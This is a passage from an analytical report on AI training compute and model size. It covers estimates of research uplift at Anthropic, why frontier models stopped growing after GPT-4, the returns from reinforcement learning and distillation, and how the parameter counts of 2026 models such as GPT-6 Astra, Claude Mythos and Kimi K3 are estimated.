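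Anthropic's staff surveys have usually produced higher numbers. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that the company surveyed 132 engineers in August 2025, and they said they could fully delegate up to 20% of their work to Claude. A later survey of heavy users, quoted in *wunan's shortform*, gave a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3, so a few people must have reported very large gains. In May, METR (2026) criticised the survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and judged that it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

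The estimate of 12 is weaker still. It came partly from informal polls on the company's Slack, which employees answered with little thought and METR treated as very weak evidence. It was also double what employees had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

Counting code avoids relying on people's opinions, but research doesn't necessarily grow in proportion to code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before AI agents, and says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. By then Claude was writing over 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its software, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged code*.

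Kwa (2026) still thinks the eightfold increase in code can tell us something about research output. He calculates that, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output under every standard economic model he tried. For example, if coding accounted for a third of the value of a researcher's work, one common formula would put the uplift at 8^(1/3), or 2. The assumption about quality is the weakest part of Kwa's argument, since AI makes it easy to write long code that nobody needs. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion.

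Large gains on one step can also have little effect on the whole. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic regularly asks new models to make some training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it run about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. This is progress on a task that AI researchers do, but Anthropic's engineers have presumably already removed most of the waste from the code they use for large training runs, so the company can't expect a similar speedup there.

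Even an accurate figure for each researcher's uplift would overstate the company's gain, because experiments don't speed up at the same rate. Anthropic's employees had earlier reported a fourfold uplift. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt interpreted this as everyone doing all their work four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. He estimated that this would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast. He thought a true fourfold speed-up very unlikely at the time and guessed about 1.55.

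By Greenblatt's calculation, the 1.7-fold contribution from AI in METR's October estimate implies an uplift of nearly 4. If Tadepalli is right about the extra compute, the true uplift is lower. Either way, it is well below the 12 that employees reported but higher than anything METR measured in its study of developers. Most of the gap with METR's study is unsurprising, since Anthropic's staff have newer models, know how to use them and can give them far more computing power.

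Published discoveries offer another way to look for an acceleration, without relying on people's reports of their own productivity. In August, METR's Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for signs that language models had raised the rate of published discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. This approach measures finished results, but it can miss an acceleration inside companies, which keep their best training methods secret. A rise in the number of mathematical proofs also wouldn't show that AI research had sped up, because proofs, unlike AI research, don't need large experiments.

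### Does faster research reduce the need for larger training runs?

Anthropic's training runs may have kept growing at their usual rate throughout the acceleration, and the sizes of Models 2, 3 and 4 are not public.

If training compute did keep growing as before, METR's estimate could mean that methods improved much faster. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that training compute grows fourfold a year and better methods add a factor of 2.5, so effective compute grows tenfold. Doubling that pace would mean hundredfold growth a year, and better methods would have to add a factor of 25 if training compute still grew fourfold. If the largest run then stopped growing but methods kept improving at that rate, effective compute would still grow 25-fold a year, compared with tenfold before the acceleration.

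On these numbers, Anthropic could stop training larger models and still make faster progress than in 2025. That would support the view that medium-large models will be enough, but it assumes that the new methods work equally well at any size. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests they may not, because much of the measured gain from better methods may come from a few changes that help more in larger training runs. If Anthropic's recent improvements are of this kind, methods would contribute much less once the largest run stopped growing. Epoch AI also thinks better data may account for most of the gains, and warns that different assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten.

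Even with smaller training runs, the acceleration might still require a lot of computing power. If Tadepalli is right, about half of the acceleration depends on computing power for experiments. A developer with far fewer chips might be able to train a medium-large model but still not match Anthropic's pace of research.

Training compute figures for the unreleased models would help settle the question. If Anthropic trained Model 4 with about the same compute as Mythos Preview, nearly all of the improvement between them came from better methods. If it used ten times as much, larger training runs probably still account for a good part of Anthropic's progress.

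## Why did the leading models stop growing after GPT-4?

For about two and a half years after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, developers trained most of the best models with less than three times the compute used for GPT-4, and many had far fewer parameters. Developers had found cheaper ways to improve a model than making it larger. Smaller models also cost less to run for a fast-growing number of users, and almost nobody had enough chips for another hundredfold jump in training compute.

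### From GPT-3 to GPT-5

When GPT-3 came out in 2020, some observers expected projects 100 times larger to follow within months. Training GPT-3 had used perhaps $5 million of computing, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and development, so they seemed easily able to afford a $500 million run. Nine months later, nobody had announced anything close to that size. Apparently few of the people who controlled the companies' budgets believed that a much larger language model would be worth the price.

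The leading models grew rapidly up to GPT-4. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (2024), Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, gives parameter counts of 117 million for GPT-1, 175 billion for GPT-3 two years later, and about 1.8 trillion for GPT-4 almost three years after that. If the trend had continued, the leading models of late 2024 would have had close to 10 trillion parameters. Erdil estimates that GPT-4o instead had about 200 billion and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion.

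OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish these figures, so Erdil inferred them from price and speed. To produce a token, chips read the model's active parameters from memory and calculate with them, so a larger model is slower and more expensive to run on the same hardware. OpenAI ran GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens a second and charged $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo, an updated GPT-4, reached at most about 55 tokens a second and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. Erdil compared these numbers with a calculation of how fast and how cheaply Nvidia's H200 chips could run GPT-4 and scaled-down versions of it, and estimated that GPT-4o was about an eighth of GPT-4's size.

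A price can also fall because a company accepts a smaller profit, and Erdil warns that the estimate could be off by a factor of two. Even then, GPT-4o would be much smaller than GPT-4. Open-weight models, whose parameter counts are public, also support the finding. Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, both did better on benchmarks than the original GPT-4.

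Training compute did not shrink the way model size did, because developers trained the smaller models on more data. The table combines Epoch AI's compute estimates, most of which are rough, with scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1e25 | 126 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 3.8e25 | 128 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 3.6e25 | 130 |
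| o1 | December 2024 | Probably less than 20% above GPT-4o | 142 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 1.1e26 to 5e26 | 137 |
| Grok 3 | Early 2025 | 4.6e26 | 139 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Probably less than GPT-4.5 | 150 |

About two years after GPT-4, Elon Musk's company xAI trained Grok 3 with about 22 times as much compute. The largest training runs kept growing throughout the pause, but the largest models were no longer clearly the best.

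The range for GPT-4.5 comes from Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the range assumes that OpenAI got 35% of that speed. Epoch AI also gives a lower figure of 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations, but it derived this from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's attempt to keep improving models through larger pretraining runs. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) compares it with GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model:

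| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science questions) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (paid programming jobs) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on all four tests, but a small model trained to reason did much better on three of them. *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big* gives GPT-4.5's price as $150 per million output tokens, 15 times that of GPT-4o. Quartz reported that at the launch Sam Altman called the model "giant" and "expensive" and said OpenAI was "out of GPUs" (AI chips). The company was already unsure whether it would keep selling developers access to the model.

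Axios' *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025) reported that larger pretraining runs had begun to yield diminishing returns. But Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, saw GPT-4.5 as an answer to critics who thought larger models had stopped improving, according to The Decoder's *GPT 4.5 is "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm"*.

*Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* tested whether larger pretraining runs still worked, using Meta's Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Meta released them within eight months, so differences between them mostly reflect compute rather than better methods. The essay extended their trend to a model with ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute and found that GPT-4.5 did at least as well as predicted. This is decent evidence that larger runs still worked, though the comparison slightly favors GPT-4.5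 because OpenAI had also had two years to improve its methods since GPT-4. GPT-4.5 seems to have disappointed people mainly because o1 had come out ten weeks earlier and was better at much of what customers wanted.

Each GPT generation up to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 was the first GPT model to use less than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, though the exact figures are uncertain. That comparison covers only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on computing for research and development was still on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

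### Why heavy use favours a smaller model

A developer trains a model once but pays to run it every time someone uses it. Before ChatGPT, few people used language models, and developers mostly tried to reach a given level of ability with as little training compute as possible. By 2024 OpenAI was spending about $1.8 billion a year running its models for users. Epoch AI's figures imply that the GPT-4.5 training run cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion at typical cloud prices.

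It can therefore make sense to spend more on training if the result is a smaller model that is just as good. A formula that DeepMind researchers published in 2022, after training more than 400 models, shows how the trade-off works. It predicts a model's loss, L, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, from the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D:

L = E + A ÷ Nᵃ + B ÷ Dᵇ

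E is the error that would remain however large the model and its training data were. The other two terms shrink as the developer adds parameters or data, so extra data can make up for having fewer parameters, up to a point.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the program DeepMind used to fit the formula had stopped too early. They reconstructed 240 of the results from a published chart and got:

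L = 1.8172 + 482.01 ÷ N^0.3478 + 2085.43 ÷ D^0.3658

DeepMind's Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752, or about 1.974. For a model a third as large, with 23.3 billion parameters, the parameter term rises from 0.0815 to 0.1194. To reach the same loss, the data term has to fall from 0.0752 to 0.0373, or about half. Because the exponent on D is small, that reduction takes 6.8 times as much data, or 9.5 trillion tokens.

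Training compute is about six FLOP per parameter per token, so it rises 2.3-fold, from 5.9e23 to 1.34e24 FLOP. Running a model takes about two FLOP per parameter per token, and the smaller model has 46.7 billion fewer parameters, so it saves about 9.3e10 FLOP on each token it processes for users. These savings offset the extra 7.5e23 FLOP of training after 8 trillion tokens, which would take 80 days if 100 million people each used 1,000 tokens a day.

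The same calculation works for other sizes:

| Parameters | Training tokens needed | Training compute | Tokens served before it costs less than the 70-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9e23 FLOP | – |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 1.3 times as much | 2.5 trillion |
| 23.3 billion | 9.5 trillion | 2.3 times as much | 8 trillion |
| 17.5 billion | 29 trillion | 5.2 times as much | 24 trillion |

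The best size depends on how much use the developer expects. Of the models in the table, the one with 35 billion parameters is the cheapest overall if it serves between about 2.5 trillion and 24 trillion tokens. A model with fewer than about 10.7 billion parameters could not match the original's performance with any amount of data, because its parameter term alone is larger than the original's two terms combined.

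These numbers depend heavily on the coefficients. With DeepMind's original ones, the model a third as large would need only three times the data and less than 1% more training compute, which would make small models look much more attractive. The new fit is more believable because it agrees with DeepMind's other two methods, which give an optimum of about 20 training tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found that this optimum held up under variations of the original analysis.

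Applying the formula to the smaller models in the table is riskier, though. The one with 23.3 billion parameters gets about 400 training tokens per parameter. In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained 47 models and found that they kept improving even at up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, but that formulas fitted at ordinary ratios of tokens to parameters overestimate how much extra tokens help at extreme ratios. *Skaling* (2026) found that a newer formula was generally more accurate than DeepMind's for models outside the range used for fitting. The smaller models may therefore need more data than the table suggests. Sardana and colleagues still concluded that a developer expecting around a billion requests should train a smaller model for longer.

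Developers improved their models by training them with more compute, without adding parameters. Llama 2 and Llama 3 both came in a version with 70 billion parameters, but Meta used much more compute to train the Llama 3 version, which scored 119 on the index, compared with 114 for Llama 2. DeepMind's findings had already caused a one-time reduction in model sizes, because the guidance that developers followed before 2022 recommended far more parameters for a given amount of data.

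Reasoning models made running costs matter more. If a model writes ten tokens of reasoning for every token the user sees, it reaches 8 trillion tokens about 11 times sooner. Users also have to wait for the reasoning, so a fast model becomes more valuable.

### Distillation

A developer can also improve a small model by training it to imitate a large one, which is called distillation. In the simplest kind, the large model writes answers or other text, and the developer trains the small model on them. A developer with access to the large model's internal workings can also train the small model on the probability the large model gives to every possible next token. In ordinary pretraining, a model is trained only on which token actually came next. After "She poured the coffee into a", the small model might learn that "cup" is very likely, "mug" a little less so, and "thermos" possible. It learns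 more from the same sentence this way, and can end up better than if it had trained on the original text alone.

Erdil thought that OpenAI and Anthropic had probably distilled GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from larger models. Amodei denied this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in January 2025, writing in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that Anthropic had not used a larger or more expensive model in any part of its training. Developers can therefore make a strong mid-sized model without distillation, and it is unclear how much distillation contributed to the shift to smaller models.

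Distillation also can't replace large models, because someone has to train the large model first. A company that relies on distillation might still be training larger models but keeping them for internal use, and estimates of training compute would miss those models. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's training compute should include the compute used to train the larger model it was distilled from, and there is no agreed answer.

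### Cheap gains from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning was probably the main reason larger pretraining runs seemed unnecessary in 2025. Developers had usually spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on everything after it. OpenAI's reasoning models then showed how much a model could gain from more reinforcement learning.

Epoch AI estimated how much pretraining this was worth. It fitted a curve relating the scores of OpenAI's ordinary models to their training compute, then calculated how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. The estimate was about nine times as much on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. For Anthropic's models the central estimate was around ten times. Letting the model think for longer when it answered accounted for about a threefold gain, which is roughly half the total because the factors multiply. The estimates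 are very uncertain. Gains were largest in mathematics and programming, and about a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially none.

In Epoch AI's illustration, a tenfold gain lets a developer cut its pretraining spending from $200 million to $20 million and get the same overall performance, with spending on later training unchanged at $2 million. OpenAI could in theory have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 instead, but this would have required many experiments on a very large model and a lot of good training tasks. Competitors were also catching up, and Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI therefore did as much reinforcement learning as it could on a smaller model and released the result as GPT-5.

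The gains were cheap partly because developers had previously spent so little on reinforcement learning. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 on this stage was enough for huge gains. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, spent about $1 million on it for R1, a model comparable to o1. OpenAI used ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for o3 as for o1, and released o3 only four months after o1.

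Developers could scale up reinforcement learning at little extra cost only while it used a small fraction of training compute. Suppose it uses 1% as much compute as pretraining. Increasing it tenfold raises the total training cost by 9%. A second tenfold increase brings it level with pretraining and multiplies the total by 1.8, and a third multiplies the total by 5.5. From then on, scaling up reinforcement learning costs about as much as scaling up the whole training run. A chart that xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 already used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

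Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* in November 2025 that the returns from further reinforcement learning would look poor. Using OpenAI's charts, he estimated that raising a model's score on a mathematics test from 20% to 80% took about 100 times as much inference compute or about 10,000 times as much compute for reinforcement learning. He expected at most another jump or two from reinforcement learning before it became too expensive. His estimate depends mainly on one company's charts for one kind of test, and better training tasks or methods could improve the returns. But it explains why developers could not count on another year of nearly free progress.

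### Too few chips for a much larger run

If GPT-5 had followed the pattern of earlier generations, training it would have taken at least 10²⁷ FLOP. Josh You of Epoch AI explains in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* why this was impractical. OpenAI had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025, and You estimates that the run would have needed at least 200,000 of them, probably more. It might have occupied half of the company's chips for three months, which You says would have been "pretty irresponsible".

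Another estimate is 800,000 chips for a run 100 times larger than GPT-4's. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An H100 is about three times as good, so the larger run would need 25,000 × 100 ÷ 3, or roughly 800,000 H100s, for the same length of time. The two estimates differ mostly because 100 times GPT-4's compute is about 2.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, twice as much as the 10²⁷ run.

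A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take about five and a half months on 200,000 H100s running at 35% of their top speed. To finish it in 90 days, OpenAI would have needed about 370,000. By one estimate, 44% of its computing power was busy serving users, which would have left about 280,000 chips for all training and research. Those chips were also spread over several sites, and training one model across distant data centres is less efficient. Only xAI's Colossus in Memphis was thought to be large enough to do such a run in one place.

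The leading models stopped growing partly because they had grown so quickly before. To train a model with 100 times more compute every two years, a company has to increase its computing capacity tenfold each year, which You considers unrealistic. A hundredfold increase every three years might be feasible, but would still require capacity to grow nearly fivefold each year. Data centres take years to build, and in early 2025 the largest ones that companies had ordered after ChatGPT's success were still unfinished.

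### Progress sped up anyway

In the same years, benchmark scores started to rise faster. The top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. METR's time horizons show a smaller acceleration, of about 40%, from October 2024.

To find out what had changed, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability and tested how well each predicted later results. On three measures, the best predictions came from fitting one straight line to reasoning models and another to the rest. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine learning problems named WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions quite different from those in which developers were training them.

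It is hard to say which change was responsible, because developers began to use more reinforcement learning, more inference compute and longer reasoning at about the same time. The index also seems to have turned upwards about five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, though that date is uncertain. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover mathematics and programming. The results show that fast progress in those fields did not require the best models to keep growing, but they are much weaker evidence about work that is harder to check.

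### Had size stopped mattering?

By the end of 2025, there were two possible explanations for the pause. One was that making models larger no longer helped much. In *Is AI progress slowing down?*, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor noted reports from late 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all run into problems with their next models. Ord wrote that growth in pretraining had stalled and expected most future gains to come from inference compute. Grok 4 seemed to fit this view, because xAI had trained it on an enormous scale and it was not markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

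The other explanation was that developers had only postponed larger models. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, wrote that pretraining was on hold until reasoning caught up. Once reinforcement learning became as expensive as pretraining, developers would have less reason to favor it over pretraining, and they would have more chips by then. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6, to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. You did not expect a new pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027.

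| | If size had stopped mattering | If growth was only postponed |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of the best models in 2026 | About the same as GPT-4.5's, or less | Clearly more than GPT-4.5's |
| Main source of progress | Better methods and longer reasoning | Larger runs as well |
| Where costs rise | Each time someone uses the model | In training too |
| Developers of medium-large models | Could match the leaders if their methods were as good | Would fall behind until they could afford larger runs |

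The evidence available at the time suggested that growth had been postponed rather than ended, at least for training compute. The chip shortage was temporary, and so was the period when reinforcement learning could deliver gains with little compute. Ord's argument showed that reinforcement learning was a poor substitute for larger pretraining runs once it needed a lot of compute, but not that those larger runs had stopped working. Grok 4 is weaker evidence against further growth than it looks, because xAI may have lacked its rivals' better methods.

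The case for a return to much larger models was weaker, since the cost of serving users would remain. A company could use far more training compute without making its model much larger by adding data or reinforcement learning. In December 2024, Erdil gave an 80% chance that most of the next generation of models would have more parameters than GPT-4, but a 60% chance that sizes would then grow less than tenfold over three years. Erdil argued that a larger model should usually beat a smaller one if given enough inference compute, because small models can lose track of long tasks or miss complicated patterns. But a model with 100 trillion parameters might cost nearly as much as hiring a person to do the work, so most customers would probably do better with a model of 1 to 10 trillion parameters and more reasoning.

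A leading model that used much more training compute than GPT-4.5 would show that growth had resumed. To show that the extra size was worth paying for, it would also have to beat smaller models developed with as much effort on reinforcement learning, a comparison that was never possible for GPT-4.5.

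## Are developers training larger models again?

Developers are training larger models again, at least as measured by training compute. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its hardware suggests a training run of roughly 8 × 10²⁶ to 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, compared with about 5 × 10²⁶ for the largest known run of 2025. Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Fable models also seem to be much bigger than its earlier ones. But the companies keep the exact sizes secret, and outsiders' estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of three.

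### What developers disclose

According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run in mid-2026 was still Grok 4's, from July 2025. Developers may have done larger ones, because Epoch AI needs some information about a model's hardware, data or performance to estimate its compute, and developers have been publishing less of it. Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP has 33 entries, ends in mid-2025, and marks the figures for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 as speculative.

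Epoch AI estimated the training compute of some models on the list from their benchmark scores, and these estimates can be off by a factor of five. In one check, the estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times the true figure. Epoch AI doesn't use this method for reasoning models, which include the leading models of 2026, because their scores also depend on how much compute they use to answer.

Developers can't hide the size of an open-weight model, since anyone can count its parameters. In July the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released the largest open-weight model so far, with 2.8 trillion parameters in total, according to the company's *Kimi K3* (2026). Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reports that only 104 billion of these are active for any one token. The previous Chinese leaders, Meituan's LongCat-2.0 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, each had 1.6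 trillion, according to Country News' *Chinese startup unveils world's largest open AI model*.

Elon Musk has said that his company's Grok 4.5 uses a base model with 1.5 trillion parameters, according to Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla*. *What Is Grok 5?* (Anna, 2026) reported in August that he has mentioned a target of about 6 trillion for Grok 5 and a release before the end of 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish parameter counts for their leading models.

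The research firm Omdia argues that parameter counts have barely grown since 2021. This was nearly true of published figures until Kimi K3. In 2021, Google researchers described Switch Transformer, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro has the same total five years later. But published figures leave out the leading American models, which are the most likely to have grown.

Parameter totals are also a poor guide to training compute. Kimi K3 has about a trillion more parameters than GPT-4, but only 104 billion of them are active. If Moonshot AI trained it on 50 trillion tokens, the run would have taken about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, only one and a half times as much as GPT-4's. Training compute could also have grown a great deal while parameter totals stayed the same.

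### How much compute did GPT-6 Astra take?

Before Astra's launch, OpenAI's vice-president of research, Aidan Clark, said that the company had pretrained the model on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate data centre in Texas. *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (吕, 2026) reports that OpenAI had never used so many GPUs for pretraining, and describes Astra as the company's largest training project so far.

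Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) says training took 90 to 120 days and puts the cost at $500 million to $1 billion, based on a price of $2.50 to $3.50 per chip per hour. It doesn't attribute the length of the run to OpenAI, so that figure is less certain than the count of 100,000 chips.

If the chips were Nvidia's GB200s, each could do about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers. At 40% of that speed for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds:

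100,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The chips are twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but which some developers now use for training.

| Length of run | 16-bit numbers | 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 120 days | 1.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 2.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

Three of the four results reach 10²⁷ FLOP. Josh You had not expected any new pretraining run to reach that level before 2027, so he was probably wrong, though only by a few months. OpenAI may have needed about half of the 200,000 chips in his estimate, because each GB200 does the work of about two and a half H100s.

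Astra also meets the standard for a very large run, which is tenfold growth in two years. In September 2024 the largest run on Epoch AI's list was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Astra used 16 to 41 times as much compute.

But Astra used only 1.7 to 4.5 times as much compute as Grok 3, which came out a year and a half earlier, in February 2025. At the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI has measured since 2020, the largest run should have grown about twelvefold in that time. Either growth has slowed or someone has done a larger run without disclosing it. Still, one of the largest runs has clearly produced one of the best models again, which was not true of Grok 3 or GPT-4.5.

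Anthropic has disclosed even less about Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April. Ryan Greenblatt guessed that the company trained it with around 10²⁷ FLOP. Another estimate, for the leading models of 2026, is 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. It assumes 200,000 H100s computing with 8-bit numbers for three months at 40% of their top speed. Both estimates are based on how much computing power the leading companies had, not on anything known about the training run, so their agreement isn't strong confirmation.

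### Estimating parameters from compute

An estimate of training compute also gives a rough idea of a model's size. If a developer uses a fixed number of tokens per active parameter, the usual rule for training compute gives:

active parameters = √(training compute ÷ (6 × tokens per parameter))

The best ratio depends on how the model is built. Meta found that about 40 tokens per parameter was best for Llama 3, which uses all its parameters for every token. For a model that uses an eighth of its parameters for each token, the best ratio seems to be about three times as high, or 120 tokens per active parameter. A run of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP would then suit a model with √(1.3 × 10²⁷ ÷ 720), or about 1.3 trillion, active parameters, trained on about 160 trillion tokens. The model would have eight times as many parameters in total, or about 10 trillion.

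This figure of 10 trillion, which comes up often in discussions of 2026 models, is the size of a well-proportioned model for that amount of compute, not the size of a particular product. Because model size grows with the square root of compute, it is not very sensitive to errors in the compute estimate. If the true compute were a quarter of the estimate, the model would be half as large.

The other assumptions matter more. A developer that wanted a model that was cheaper to run could halve the active parameters and double the training data, which would bring the total down to 5 trillion parameters for the same compute. A developer could also use a smaller share of the parameters for each token. Kimi K3 uses one in 27. At one in 30, the best ratio of tokens to parameters would rise to about 240, and the same run would suit a model with about 28 trillion parameters. So even if the compute estimate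 is exactly right, the method gives anything from 5 trillion to 28 trillion parameters.

### Estimating parameters from price and speed

Larger models cost more to run, and Erdil used this to estimate that GPT-4o was much smaller than GPT-4. Todd similarly noted that Mythos Preview cost about five times as much as Anthropic's previous models and took this as a sign that it was about five times larger.

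The price of its successor shows why this reasoning is weak. Claude Mythos 5 costs $10 per million input tokens and Claude Opus 4.6 costs $5, so by the same method Mythos 5 would be only twice as large as Opus 4.6. Anthropic might have made Mythos 5 smaller than its predecessor, but it might also have accepted a lower profit or had more chips available. Even Erdil's estimates, which also used data on speed, could be off by a factor of two, so an estimate from price alone is probably less accurate.

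Price is also a better guide to a model's active parameters than to its total parameters, because a developer can add experts without making each token take much more computation, as long as the chips have enough memory to hold them all.

### Estimating parameters from rare facts

Researchers can estimate a model's total parameters by testing how many obscure facts it knows. Nobody can use general knowledge to work out when a small university opened, so a model that gets the year right without looking it up has probably stored it. Each parameter can hold only about two to four bits of such information. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) compiled 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. An easy one asks for the capital of Portugal, and a hard one might ask about the field and work of a little-known computer scientist.

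Li tested 93 open-weight models of known size. Scores rose by 15.9 percentage points for every tenfold increase in total parameters. In models with experts, the total predicted scores much better than the active count did, explaining 67% of the variation instead of 41%. The difference between two models' scores therefore gives an estimate of their relative size:

size ratio = 10^(difference in score ÷ 15.9)

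GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% and GPT-5.4 scored 72.3%. The difference of 10.3 points implies that GPT-5.5 is about 4.4 times as large.

| Model | Score | Estimated total parameters | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.5% | 2.0 trillion | 0.6–6.3 trillion |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.3% | 1.1 trillion | 0.3–3.4 trillion |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 4.7 trillion | 1.5–15.1 trillion |
| Grok 4 | 76.6% | 2.0 trillion | 0.6–6.3 trillion |
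| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.1% | 1.6 trillion | 0.5–5.1 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 0.2 trillion | 0.1–0.8 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.5% | 3.5 trillion | 1.1–11.2 trillion |

The ranges are wide because one percentage point changes the estimate by about 16%. When Li hid each known model's size and estimated it from the others, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two of the true size. The worst estimate, for Nvidia's Nemotron-70B, was seven times too large. Errors may be larger for the leading models, because the largest known sizes Li had were 1 trillion and 1.6 trillion parameters. Kimi K3 would be a useful check because it is closer in size to the leading models.

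The method also counts "I don't know" as not knowing, and newer Claude models decline to answer more often. The estimate for Opus 4.8 is therefore almost certainly too low, and the one for Fable 5 may be too. Li gives no estimates for the Gemini 3 models, because Gemini 3.1 Pro helped determine which questions counted as hard.

Li's first version gave a much higher estimate for GPT-5.5, 9.7 trillion parameters, which spread widely online. In *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, Benjamin and Lawrence reran the analysis and found two serious problems. The paper described a penalty for wrong answers that could make a score negative, but the code raised negative scores to zero. This raised the scores of small models, which guess more, so a given gain in score implied a much larger gain in size. About 9% of the questions were also ambiguous or listed a wrong answer as correct. For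 example, some asked about a researcher who shared a name with several others.

Fixing both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion. Benjamin and Lawrence didn't think this was the true size either. They took the change as a sign that the method was too sensitive to scoring choices. Li then dropped the penalty, removed 89 ambiguous questions and arrived at 4.7 trillion.

The same basic test has produced estimates of 1.5, 4.7 and 9.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5, so it is not much use for finding the model's actual size. Its ranking of models is more believable. GPT-5.5 correctly answers far more questions about obscure facts than any earlier version of GPT-5, which would be hard to explain if OpenAI had kept its models the same size. Fable 5, which is in the same class as Mythos, is estimated to be about 2.2 times as large as Opus 4.6. That is close to the twofold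 price difference between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.6, but both figures are too rough for the match to mean much.

Ten trillion parameters is within the estimated range for GPT-5.5 and near the top of the range for Fable 5. If the central estimates are right instead, the companies probably chose smaller models than their compute allowed, to keep running costs down.

### What did the extra size buy?

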